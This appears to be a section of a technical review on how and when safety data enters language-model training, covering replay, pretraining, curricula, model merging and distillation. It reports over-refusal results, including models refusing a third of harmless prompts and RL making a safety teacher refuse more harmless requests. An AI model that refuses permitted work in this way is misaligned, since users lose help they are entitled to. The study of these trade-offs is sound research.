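The number of distinct safety examples matters as well as their share of the training data. A 5 per cent share is 270 examples in a stage of 5,400 and 50,000 in a stage of a million. A developer with only 270 safety examples would have to use each one nearly 200 times to reach 5 per cent of the larger stage, and the repeated examples would not cover any new kinds of harm.

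Small random samples can also miss rare harms. If fraud makes up 1 per cent of a safety dataset, a random sample of 112 examples will contain no fraud about a third of the time. The overall safety score might still recover, because a test with the same proportions would contain little fraud. Sampling a minimum number of examples from each category would easily fix this. The developer could also add more examples from the categories that earlier fine-tuning had weakened most, which in Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments included fraud and malware.

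#### Similarity of formats

Replay may also fail to protect against harmful requests worded differently from the replayed examples. Bianchi and colleagues compared safety examples written as questions ("How do I break into a house?") with the same requests written as instructions to produce a guide. Models trained on the questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the instructions. An even mix of the two worked about as well as instructions alone, so varying the wording may help more than adding examples of one kind.

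The format of the later task matters too. In Ung and colleagues' safety results, models mostly seem to forget more when the later task uses the same kind of answer, although the paper suggests that a shared question-and-answer format helps a model keep what it learned. Scores on a social-bias task with lettered answers fell 43 and 47 points after capability tasks that also used letters, and 14 points after one with yes-or-no answers. Scores on a toxicity task with two possible answers fell 38 points after the yes-or-no task, and 4 and 7 points after the lettered ones. Perhaps the new task overwrites the old one most easily when both use the same kind of answer for different judgements.

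*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also lists similarity between safety data and later training data among the proposed causes of lost safety. If that is right, a later stage whose data closely resembles the safety data may need more replay than a stage whose data is less similar, even though it looks like a smaller change.

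## Does it help to start safety training earlier or order it by difficulty?

Putting safety data into pretraining can make a model safer and help it stay safe after later fine-tuning, but in most experiments that show this, the early-start models also got more safety data. In the best-controlled comparison, an earlier start improved the model's choices in moral dilemmas but not its resistance to jailbreaks. Ordering safety examples from easy to hard helped in one controlled study, but the training in that study included no helpfulness examples.

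### Safety data in pretraining

In an early test, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens of text. A classifier scored each sentence, and a marker before the sentence labeled it good or bad. The model still learned from offensive text, but the developer could ask for "good" text when generating. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with markers throughout.

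Korbak and colleagues also tried adding the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training. The models' scores for revealing personal information were 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with markers for the last half and 0.0023 with markers for the last tenth. Starting earlier worked better, but it also meant more marked text, and they link the benefit to the amount of feedback. Models trained with markers did about as well as ordinary ones on language tasks but worse on a coding test. The experiment didn't test whether the benefit survived later harmless fine-tuning.

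Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier start in *Safety Pretraining*, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. From the start of pretraining, they trained models on harmful web text rewritten to explain its risks, along with refusal dialogues and moral lessons made from the most harmful of that text. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages. All models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals, followed by SFT on school mathematics.

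Before instruction tuning, 44 per cent of attacks succeeded against the ordinary model and 11 per cent against the safety-pretrained one. Instruction tuning brought both rates close to zero, according to the paper, but they diverged again after the mathematics stage. The table shows how the success rate after that stage changed as the researchers added one kind of data at a time.

| Pretraining data | Successful attacks after mathematics (%) |
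|---|---|
| Unmodified | 38.8 |
| Only the safest text | 43.8 |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6 |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1 |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0 |

The full method reached about 8 per cent by also using the tags. As the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam drops the candidate continuations most likely to lead to a warning tag. The data alone therefore account for about 19 of the 30 points gained, and the rest depends on the tags and SafeBeam.

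Scores on standard capability benchmarks were about the same as with ordinary pretraining. Maini and colleagues also found no increase in over-refusal on their main test. But Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that the released model refused 33.2 per cent of harmless prompts on two other tests. Different instruction-tuning data reduced this to 17.3 per cent but let more attacks succeed.

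These results show that safety data in pretraining can help. They don't show that the same data would help less if it came later. Attack success after the mathematics stage was about 8 per cent with tags in pretraining and about 30 per cent with tags only in instruction tuning, but the second model also had ordinary pretraining and far fewer tagged examples, so timing wasn't the only difference.

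### Starting partway through pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data entered pretraining. They used the same kinds of data and model size, and pretrained on 600 billion tokens. Before adding the safety data, they trained each model only on text that a filter had classified as safe.

| Safety data enter after | Tokens left in pretraining (billions) | Average capability (%) | TriviaQA, factual questions (%) |
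|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 | 37.2 | 12.7 |
| 20% | 480 | 36.7 | 10.0 |
| 60% | 240 | 35.6 | 5.8 |
| Never | 0 | 36.1 | 6.0 |

With ordinary text generation, the models that started safety training 20 or 60 per cent of the way through training were the safest, both before and after instruction tuning. After harmless fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20 per cent was best. With SafeBeam, starting at 0 per cent was best, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag meant.

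Starting safety training earlier did not reduce capability. The average capability score changed little, but factual accuracy was about twice as high with the earliest start as with the latest, possibly because the rewritten documents restored facts that the filter had removed.

Sam and colleagues acknowledge that models that started safety training earlier also saw more safety data. They argue that timing must matter too, because more safety data did not consistently make the models safer. That doesn't follow, since a moderate amount could be better than a large amount regardless of when the model sees it. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount, they could have given every model the same 100 billion tokens of safety data, starting at different points in training.

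### The same data, earlier or later

Minder and colleagues come much closer to isolating timing. They added short first-person reflections to about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each reflection evaluated the preceding text against a written set of values, and together they totaled about 2.7 billion tokens. One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another trained on them only in midtraining, here meaning the final part of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. In midtraining, the second model processed the annotated documents again but was trained to predict only the reflections, so both models learned to predict exactly the same tokens.

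All models then had the same SFT. The table shows how many percentage points better the early-start model did than the late-start one.

| Test | 1.7B parameters, 100B tokens | 3B parameters, 500B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding risky choices in moral dilemmas | about 4 | 19 |
| Hard questions about the written values | about 7 | 14 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | none | none |

Starting late protected against jailbreaks as well as starting early, or slightly better, at both model sizes. At the larger size, both beat ordinary pretraining, so safety data in pretraining helped here, but it didn't need to come early. Capability generally didn't decline, except for a small drop in the larger models trained on the reflections in midtraining.

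The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. The success rate of attacks using one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent, and starting safety training early gave no clear protection. Replaying 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2 per cent for every model. The models that started safety training early kept their lead on the dilemmas and the questions about values, although their scores fell.

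Refusals survived better in Maini and colleagues' experiment, but either of two differences in the training data could matter more than timing. Their pretraining data contained actual refusals, whereas the reflections mostly taught the model to judge what it read. Their rewritten text alone also came to about 100 billion tokens, far more than the reflections.

Even this comparison doesn't hold everything equal, because the learning rate was falling during midtraining, so the late-start model may have had weaker training on the reflections. The scores for values are based on the probabilities the models gave to fixed options, because the models often hedged or refused when answering freely. The advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the SFT answers matched the style of the reflections, so a developer who used ordinary SFT data might see little of it.

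Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, found a late start more promising. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that included about 1 per cent synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well. In multiple-choice scenarios, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent. After SFT, DPO and a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the share was 9 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained without the added documents. Average capability fell by at most four points.

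Adding such documents only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. In the full recipe, that last tenth contained about 500 million of the 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, so starting late seems to have worked well with much less data. The documents described situations like those in the test questions, which may have made them easier to learn late. However, the full recipe also cut misaligned choices from 40 to 6 per cent on questions without matching documents.

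Other work suggests that adding safety text late in pretraining can help preserve safety during later preference training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, one on safety text and the other on ordinary web text at the end of pretraining. Later preference training lowered safety by an average of 10.5 points in the version trained on safety text and 25.3 points in the other. Both versions received their text at the same stage, so the result is evidence for adding safety text, not for adding it earlier. However, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override what midtraining had taught.

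#### A fixed budget split between two stages

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, held the amount of data fixed in another way. They put a share of a music dataset into the pretraining of 135-million-parameter models and kept the rest for post-training. Each model was trained on every music text once. They then fine-tuned the models on chemistry and measured how much the models had forgotten about music.

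Putting more of the music data into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training but better after the chemistry stage. If this holds for refusals, a developer who chose between recipes by testing the model at the end of post-training could pick the one that causes the most loss of refusal behavior in later training. But these experiments measured loss on text about music, chemistry and general instructions, not safety.

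The theory behind this result uses a simple network whose output for one feature is $ab$, the product of two weights. If the target is $t$, the loss and its gradient are

$$L=\tfrac12(ab-t)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=b(ab-t),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=a(ab-t).$$

If pretraining leaves both $a$ and $b$ at zero, both gradients are zero and post-training can't learn the feature. It has to change features that other tasks share instead, and later fine-tuning can then overwrite them. A little early exposure makes $a$ and $b$ non-zero, so post-training can strengthen a separate feature that later fine-tuning doesn't change. Real weights are rarely exactly zero, so the theory exaggerates the difference, but it explains how a small amount of early data could have a lasting effect.

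### Ordering examples from easy to hard

A curriculum orders the examples within a training run, usually from easy to hard. For safety, it might start with plain requests for dangerous help and move on to disguised ones. Soviany, Ionescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *Curriculum Learning* that the developer needs a way to rank the examples and a rule for how quickly to introduce the harder ones.

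There is reason to doubt that ordering training by difficulty helps in general. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) compared thousands of orderings on small image-classification tasks. An easy-to-hard order could help when training time was short or the data were noisy, but a hard-to-easy order did not. The study also included runs in which the pool of examples grew over time but the order was random, to test whether any benefit came from the growing pool rather than the ranking.

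*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* is the most relevant test on language models. It used DPO on pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer, starting from three models whose built-in refusals had been removed. To rank the pairs by difficulty, the researchers had the starting model answer each prompt, then used text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) to compare its answer with the safe and unsafe ones. A pair counted as easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe one.

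The table averages harmful answers over three sets of test prompts and three random seeds.

| Training | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) | Yi-1.5-9B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 |
| Easy to hard | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Growing pool | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 |
| Three stages, shuffled within each | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 |
| Three stages, growing pool within each | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

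Both staged methods also update the reference model between stages. The paper's own method, in the last row, lowers the average across models by 13.6 points relative to a random shuffle. Only the method in the second row changes just the order, and it lowers the average by 4.2 points. The gain is fairly clear on Llama and Yi, but on Qwen it is small compared with the variation between seeds.

Most of the remaining gain may come from repeating some examples more than others. After a fraction $s$ of training, the growing pool contains roughly the easiest $\sqrt{s}$ of the examples, if it starts almost empty. An example whose difficulty rank is $d$, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, enters when $s=d^2$. Compared with a random shuffle, the expected number of times it appears is then

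$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}}=2(1-d).$$

The easiest examples therefore appear about twice as often as in a shuffled run, while those at the 90th percentile of difficulty appear only a fifth as often. Both runs have the same number of steps, but they train the model on different mixes of examples. A shuffled run that repeated each example as many times as the ordered run does would show how much of the gain comes from order.

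The full method left general ability within about three points of ordinary DPO and caused almost no over-refusal. Models that still had their original safety training already gave harmful answers rarely, so the method had little room to improve them. The data also contained no helpfulness pairs, which matters more for the choice between separate and mixed training.

#### The missing experiment

None of these experiments compares a curriculum over mixed safety and helpfulness data with a random shuffle of the same data. Such a comparison could be confounded if the difficulty ranking put the safety examples last, because training from easy to hard would then also mean training safety after helpfulness.

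A better design would rank the two kinds of example separately and keep their proportions constant throughout the run. It would compare easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and shuffled orders, using each example equally often and keeping the same reference model and learning-rate schedule. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) used a similar control in general pretraining. It took the data a curriculum had used up to its best point, shuffled them and trained again. The shuffled subset beat a random ordering of the full data, but the curriculum did better still, so both the choice of examples and their order helped.

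A safety version of the experiment should measure harmful answers, over-refusal and helpfulness at the end of the run, and again after fine-tuning on harmless data. A curriculum that looks no better at first could still make refusals last longer, just as early exposure to music made what the model learned about it last longer.

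## What do published training recipes do?

Developers usually include safety data in several stages and mix it with helpfulness data, but they rarely report comparing this schedule with others. Their published tests mostly compare amounts of safety data. Two recent recipes train separate models for safety and other abilities, then combine them, which is a third option besides sequential and mixed training.

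### Mixing in several stages

Five influential recipes used safety data at different points:

| Recipe | Stages with safety data | Related test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's assistant (2022) | Reward model and RL | Varied the balance between the two kinds of data |
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT and RLHF | Varied the amount of safety data |
| Llama 3 (2024) | SFT and DPO, over several rounds | Varied the share of safety data at two model sizes |
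| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT and DPO, but not the final RL stage | Removed the safety data from SFT |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Final RL stage | Reported one benchmark score without safety RL |

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes Anthropic's recipe. Anthropic trained one reward model on human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness, then ran RL on both kinds of prompt. Larger reward models were more robust to changes in the proportions of the two kinds of data.

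Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, because a single model may not score both well when they conflict. During RL, the safety model provided the reward if the prompt was likely to draw unsafe answers or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the helpfulness model provided it. To test the effect of adding safety data, Meta kept the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and raised the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Safety improved and the average helpfulness score held steady, although the model refused more borderline but harmless prompts. With Llama 3, Meta found that smaller models needed a larger share of safety data.

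Removing the safety data from Tülu 3's SFT stage lowered the safety scores and barely affected other scores. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average over six safety tests fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after the final RL stage, which used only mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Most of the decline came during DPO, even though that stage included safety prompts.

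DeepSeek-R1's training ends with an RL stage that covers reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness together. The helpfulness reward is based only on the final answer, while the harmlessness reward also covers the reasoning before it. DeepSeek reports that the model scored 63.7 per cent on a Chinese test of short factual questions and would have exceeded 70 per cent without safety RL, which made it refuse some questions. The lower score resulted from adding safety training, but not necessarily from adding it last.

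### Training apart and combining later

A developer can make two copies of a model, train one for safety and the other for helpfulness, and then merge them. Neither kind of training can erase the other, and neither team has to wait for the other to finish. The simplest method, linear merging, averages the weights of the two models:

$$\theta=\alpha\,\theta_{\text{safe}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{help}}.$$

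The developer can then change $\alpha$ and test the result without any further training.

In the earlier one-weight example, the safety model ends at 0 and the helpfulness model at 1, so $\alpha=0.8$ gives 0.2, the same as joint training. With more weights, a single $\alpha$ usually can't match joint training. Suppose the model has a second weight $y$ with the curvatures swapped, so that its safety loss is $\tfrac12y^2$ and its helpfulness loss $2(y-1)^2$.

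| Training | $x$ | $y$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Merged with the best $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Safety, then helpfulness to convergence | 1 | 1 | 2.50 |
| Helpfulness, then safety to convergence | 0 | 0 | 2.50 |

Merging does better here than either sequence but worse than joint training. In a real network, the average of two good models can also be worse than either model, because the loss may rise between their weights. This is less likely if both models started from the same weights and didn't move far from them.

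Another method, task arithmetic, adds both models' changes to the starting weights $\theta_0$, which gives $\theta_{\text{safe}}+\theta_{\text{help}}-\theta_0$. In the ideal case described earlier, the same sum applied to log-probabilities produces exactly the jointly trained model:

$$\log\pi=\log\pi_{\text{safe}}+\log\pi_{\text{help}}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}+\text{constant}.$$

A network's log-probabilities aren't a linear function of its weights, though, so adding the changes in weights only approximates this.

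### Command A

Merging is central to the recipe in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes a business-oriented model with 111 billion parameters. Post-training has six steps:

1. train a general instruction-following model;
2. fine-tune six copies of it with SFT, for code, safety, answering from retrieved documents, mathematics, multilingual use and long documents;
3. merge the six experts;
4. train six new experts from the merged model, using preference training or RL;
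5. merge again;
6. "polish" the result with further training.

The safety expert's training is itself mixed. In its preference stage, the loss gives equal weight to two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\text{helpfulness pairs})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\text{safety examples}).$$

Cohere combined SFT with IPO, a preference method similar to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the preferred and rejected answers instead of an ever wider one. It chose this combination after finding that SFT was more efficient at making the model safer, while preference training was crucial for limiting over-refusal. This held for models with 8 billion and 111 billion parameters. DPO worked about as well as IPO, but SLiC gave a worse balance between refusing too much and too little.

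To discourage over-refusal, the training data also included factual questions about dangerous topics and harmless requests worded like harmful ones.

The other experts also trained on a little data from outside their own areas. The developers added this data after they left one expert out of a merge at a time and found cases where one expert damaged the abilities of others. Even small differences in style or formatting between experts could cause problems, and consistency between experts mattered more than the best possible performance from each one.

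Cohere merged its expert models linearly because more complex methods gave no significant improvement. It searched for the merging weights partly by hand. Giving an expert more weight usually improved performance in that expert's area, but the losses in other areas were much harder to predict. Merging took little compute, but testing each candidate took a lot because about 500 measures informed the final model.

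Cohere's polishing step begins with SFT on the best of four sampled answers to each prompt, as ranked by a reward model. It then alternates between preference training on fixed pairs and RL on new answers until human ratings stop improving. Cohere reports that this step did more than any other to help the model respond both safely and helpfully.

That isn't necessarily evidence for a final safety stage. The report gives no figures to support the claim, and polishing combines three training methods with a broad mix of tasks, including reasoning, code and multilingual prompts. Polishing may have helped because it came last, because its data were better, or because it repaired damage from merging. The alternation is also between algorithms rather than between safety and helpfulness.

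### Merging compared with mixing

Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at Cohere had already compared merging models to training on mixed data, using a smaller model, in *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2024). They started from a version of Aya 23 8B that its developers had not optimised for safety. They trained one model on general data, one on safety data and one on a mixture with 15 per cent safety data, then merged the first two. They tested the models in six languages.

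Besides linear merging, they tried three methods. SLERP moves between the two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES keeps only the larger changes and, where the models changed a weight in opposite directions, uses the majority direction. DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the changes, then applies TIES. In the table, "harm reduced" is the percentage drop in harmful answers relative to the starting model, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the new model's answers on general prompts.

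| Model | SFT: harm reduced (%) | SFT: win rate (%) | DPO: harm reduced (%) | DPO: win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| 15% safety mixture | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP merge | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
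| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

SLERP beat the mixture on both measures, under both SFT and DPO. With DPO, it reduced harm by 3.1 points more than the mixture did and had a win rate 7 points higher. The other methods were less consistent. With DPO, TIES reduced harm by 10.4 points more than the mixture did, but its win rate was 7.4 points lower.

However, the mixture was a weak baseline. Under DPO, the model trained only on safety data beat the mixture on both measures, which is hard to reconcile with the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness. The SLERP merge had a win rate only three points higher than the safety-only model's, and its harm reduction was more than ten points lower. A better mixture might have closed much of the gap with merging.

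The amount of training data probably differed too. The datasets follow those in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, whose mixed set was much smaller than its general one. If the sizes were the same here, the merged model's training used nearly twice as many examples as the mixed model's.

Under SFT, SLERP's small advantage in safety came almost entirely from Hindi, where it reduced harm by 65.1 per cent, compared with 47.3 per cent for the mixture. SLERP was also five points better in French, but worse in English, Arabic, Spanish and Russian.

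SLERP may have done better than linear merging because Aakanksha and colleagues let the balance between the two models vary across the network for every method except linear merging. That is a more likely explanation than SLERP's arc, because the angle between two models fine-tuned from the same weights is usually small, and at small angles the arc is nearly a straight line. The explanation would also fit the finding for Command A that SLERP offered no significant gain.

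They also tested whether to merge before or after DPO. Merging first reduced harm by 61.2 per cent with a win rate of 74.0, while merging afterwards reduced it by 57.8 per cent with a win rate of 78.0. They consider merging first better for alignment, but it only moved the balance towards safety.

In another experiment, they trained a separate model for each language on a mixture of safety and general data, then merged the six models. The merged model reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more than a single model trained on all six languages, and its win rate was up to 3.8 points higher. Merging can therefore help even when each model was trained on safety and helpfulness together.

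#### A wider comparison

A later paper with the same main title tested more methods and added honesty as a third objective. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, used DPO on ten preference datasets and compared three ways of mixing them with 13 ways of merging separately trained models. One of the merging methods, RESM, was their own. It works layer by layer:

1. subtract the starting weights from each trained model's weights to get its changes;
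2. split each model's changes into perpendicular directions, ranked by size;
3. keep a share $0.2+0.6\,\Omega$ of the directions, where $\Omega$ is the share of weights in the layer that hardly changed;
4. give more influence to models with more unusually large changes, defined as more than three standard deviations above the average;
5. adjust the directions so that different models' changes interfere less, then add them to the starting weights.

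The table compares RESM with the best mixture. SALAD-Bench measures safety on harmful requests, and a higher OR-Bench score means fewer refusals of harmless ones. The overall gain is the average of the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | SALAD-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 58.79 | 53.50 | 91.16 | 26.97 | – |
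| Llama 3 8B, best mixture | 60.35 | 55.60 | 92.10 | 50.11 | 10.16 |
| Llama 3 8B, RESM | 59.62 | 58.20 | 89.92 | 69.27 | 14.97 |
| Mistral 7B, before | 41.70 | 62.17 | 78.07 | 74.68 | – |
| Mistral 7B, best mixture | 42.50 | 62.05 | 81.85 | 75.28 | 1.53 |
| Mistral 7B, RESM | 43.15 | 61.50 | 84.25 | 80.25 | 3.36 |

On Llama, RESM's overall gain comes mostly from refusing fewer harmless requests. On harmful requests, it was less safe than the mixture and even less safe than the starting model. Yang and colleagues average the two benchmarks into one harmlessness score, which hides this. The Mistral result is more convincing because RESM beat the mixture on both benchmarks and on helpfulness, and was only slightly worse on honesty.

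The paper also gives the mixture's average harmlessness score on Llama as 73.2, but the two scores average 71.1. The correct average would lower the mixture's overall gain to about 9.0 per cent, so the error makes merging look slightly worse by comparison.

Of the merging methods, only RESM and the closely related TSVM had a higher overall gain than the best mixture on both models. Plain averaging did worse than the mixture on both. A developer who chose a merging method without testing it could easily end up with a worse model than a well-chosen mixture would produce.

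Yang and colleagues also trained models with DPO in three successive stages, using data on helpfulness and honesty, then helpfulness and harmlessness, then helpfulness alone. They report that merging models using RESM gave better overall results than the model from the last stage.

### Beam

Reflection's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, about 23 billion of them active for each token. Its developers separately trained two teacher models, one for reasoning and agent tasks and the other for safety, helpfulness and conversation. They then combined the two by distillation, training a third model, the student, to imitate both.

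#### Training the safety teacher

Safety data made up only 1.6 per cent of the safety teacher's SFT examples and 0.2 per cent of the tokens. It covered direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. After each round of training, the developers searched for prompts that made the model misbehave or over-refuse, and added them to the data for the next round.

The answers came from a model that was given the safety policy and reasoned about each request. Another model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A rewriting step then removed signs that the reasoning was recited from a policy, and the safety teacher was trained on the result without being given the policy.

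A small amount of SFT can matter because RL can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces. Reflection describes this with an equation from population genetics. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share $p$ of answers and its reward is $g$ standard deviations above that of the alternatives. Its log-odds $L$ then change at a rate of about

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2c\,g\,p(1-p),$$

where $c$ is a constant estimated from one training run. For the same $g$, the log-odds of a behaviour that appears in half of all answers grow about 25 times as fast as those of one that appears in 1 per cent. A related equation predicted how much rewards would rise across 318 runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted and actual gains.

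RL for the safety teacher mixed safety tasks with others such as instruction following, factual accuracy and conversation. The safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5 per cent and ranged from single questions to tool use. The model passed on harmful requests if it refused or redirected the conversation, and on harmless requests if it answered. The helpfulness reward also penalised unwarranted refusals.

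Five of every six safety tasks were harmful, so a model that refused everything would pass 83 per cent of them. This imbalance might help explain why RL made the teacher more cautious. Relative to the SFT model, refusal or redirection of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent and compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. Distillation then lowered refusal or redirection of harmful requests by 4.4 per cent and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9 per cent.

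These are relative changes. If each is relative to the previous stage, the final model's published rates imply roughly the following:

| Model | Harmful requests refused or redirected (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teacher after SFT | 86 | 83 |
| Safety teacher after RL | 93 | 74 |
| Student after distillation | 88.9 | 81.5 |

From SFT to the final model, safety rises by about three points and compliance falls by about one. A developer who tested only the teacher after RL would have seen a much worse trade-off.

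Model size also mattered. In earlier versions, increasing the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe cut the over-refusal rate by 48.7 per cent in relative terms, but it also lowered the score for handling harmful requests by 3.1 per cent.

#### Distilling two teachers into one student

The student began with SFT on both teachers' training data and on answers that the teachers had written. SFT alone didn't recover both teachers' performance, so the developers added on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher supplies the target at every token. The loss is the average over tokens of

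$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\;\big\|\;\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is what the student has written so far. It compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token. There is no other reward.

The safety teacher supervises all safety and conversation prompts, the other teacher supervises all code and mathematics prompts, and they each supervise about half of the answers to instruction-following prompts. Each training step uses 512 tasks with eight answers per task.

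Distillation is therefore a form of mixed training that uses the teachers' predictions in place of the original rewards. It also avoids the problem described earlier, where a later stage includes no dangerous prompts, because the safety teacher continues to supervise the student on those prompts while the student learns other tasks.

The student kept most of what its teachers could do. It scored 96.9 per cent on the AIME 2026 mathematics test, compared with 97.3 for the reasoning teacher, and 79.3 on one test of instruction following, compared with 77.3 for the safety teacher. It fell behind on some tests, such as the coding test DeepSWE, where it scored 40.2 and the reasoning teacher 43.4. This is good evidence that distillation can combine two specialists. To find out whether distillation works better than ordinary mixing, the developers would need to compare the student with a single model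 trained by RL on both teachers' tasks.

It is also unclear why the student was less cautious than its safety teacher. It may have imitated the teacher imperfectly, or learning from the other teacher may have changed how it handled safety prompts. The student did not start from the safety teacher's weights, so it didn't recover its willingness to answer harmless requests as a model might during a later helpfulness stage, and it may never have lost that willingness.

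A student with two teachers could also learn to behave like one or the other depending on how the prompt looks, which Reflection calls split-braining. The developers tested this by putting difficult reasoning problems into conversational prompts, and found no significant loss of reasoning performance. But models sometimes didn't respond to small changes, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the safety teacher. The more important test for safety would put a harmful request inside an ordinary coding task, where the prompt looks like the reasoning teacher's data but only the safety teacher was trained to give the right response.
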